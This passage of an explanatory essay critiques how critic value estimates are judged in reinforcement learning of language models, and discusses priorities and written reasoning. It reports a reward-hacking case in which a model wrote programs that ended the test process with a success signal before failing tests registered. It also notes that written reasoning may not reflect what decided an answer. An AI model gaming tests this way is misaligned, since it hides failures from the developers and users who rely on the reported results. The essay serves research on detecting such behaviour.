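A critic can score high even when the policy is useless, because a value predicts how well the current policy will do. If a model nearly always fails, a critic that predicts failure is usually right. The measure also ignores constant errors, so estimates that were all exactly 0.3 too high would still get a perfect score of 1.

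The targets are a further problem. As Chen and colleagues explain, common training software sets the target to the critic's own estimate plus the estimated advantage. For a token with n actions left, including that token, this works out as

target = (1 − λ)(V₁ + λV₂ + … + λⁿ⁻²Vₙ₋₁) + λⁿ⁻¹R

where Vₖ is the critic's estimate k tokens later and R is the final reward. Kim and colleagues set λ to 0.95. With 100 tokens left, the reward then has a weight of 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%, and the critic's own later estimates make up the other 99.4%. If their critics learned from such targets, a critic could score above 0.95 largely by agreeing with itself.

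Kim and colleagues infer that a poorly fitted critic doesn't explain the decline. They are right about the critic's fit to its targets, but the figure doesn't rule out that its values were wrong. Checking this would require comparing the estimates with the rewards the model went on to earn, preferably on tasks outside the training batch. They ran each method only once, and they don't conclude that critics can't work for this kind of training.

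### Predicted scores, priorities and written reasoning

When a task's only reward is for passing a check, the state value can't show what the model would give up to pass, since nothing else counts towards the reward. A critic trained on this reward will rate passing above failing whatever the model's priorities are, because the developers chose to reward passing.

A high score also does not show how the model will pass. In an early run on programming problems, Kim and colleagues' model learned to write programs that ended the test process with a success signal before a failing test could register. The researchers fixed the grader and excluded the run. Under the original grader, an accurate critic would have rated such a program as highly as a correct solution, although a person who reads the program can see the difference.

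Choices between conflicting outcomes are better evidence of priorities. *BACH-V* (2026) studies "values" in the everyday sense of what people consider important, not predicted rewards. It gives a model the same choice many times, records how often the model picks each option, and measures how the proportions change when the experimenters amplify a particular human value in the model's activations. A researcher could test a coding model similarly by giving it faulty tests and seeing whether it games them or reports the fault and fails them.

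A model's written reasoning can include details that a state value lacks, such as a plan to end the test process early or the sentence where the arithmetic went wrong. But when only the final answer earns a reward, training doesn't check that the written reasons are the ones that determined the answer. Although a state value gives no reasons, anyone can test it against results.

A reader who suspects that one sentence made an answer go wrong can have the model continue 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. If the success rate falls from 70% to 10%, the sentence almost certainly caused the failure, even if the model later gives a different explanation.
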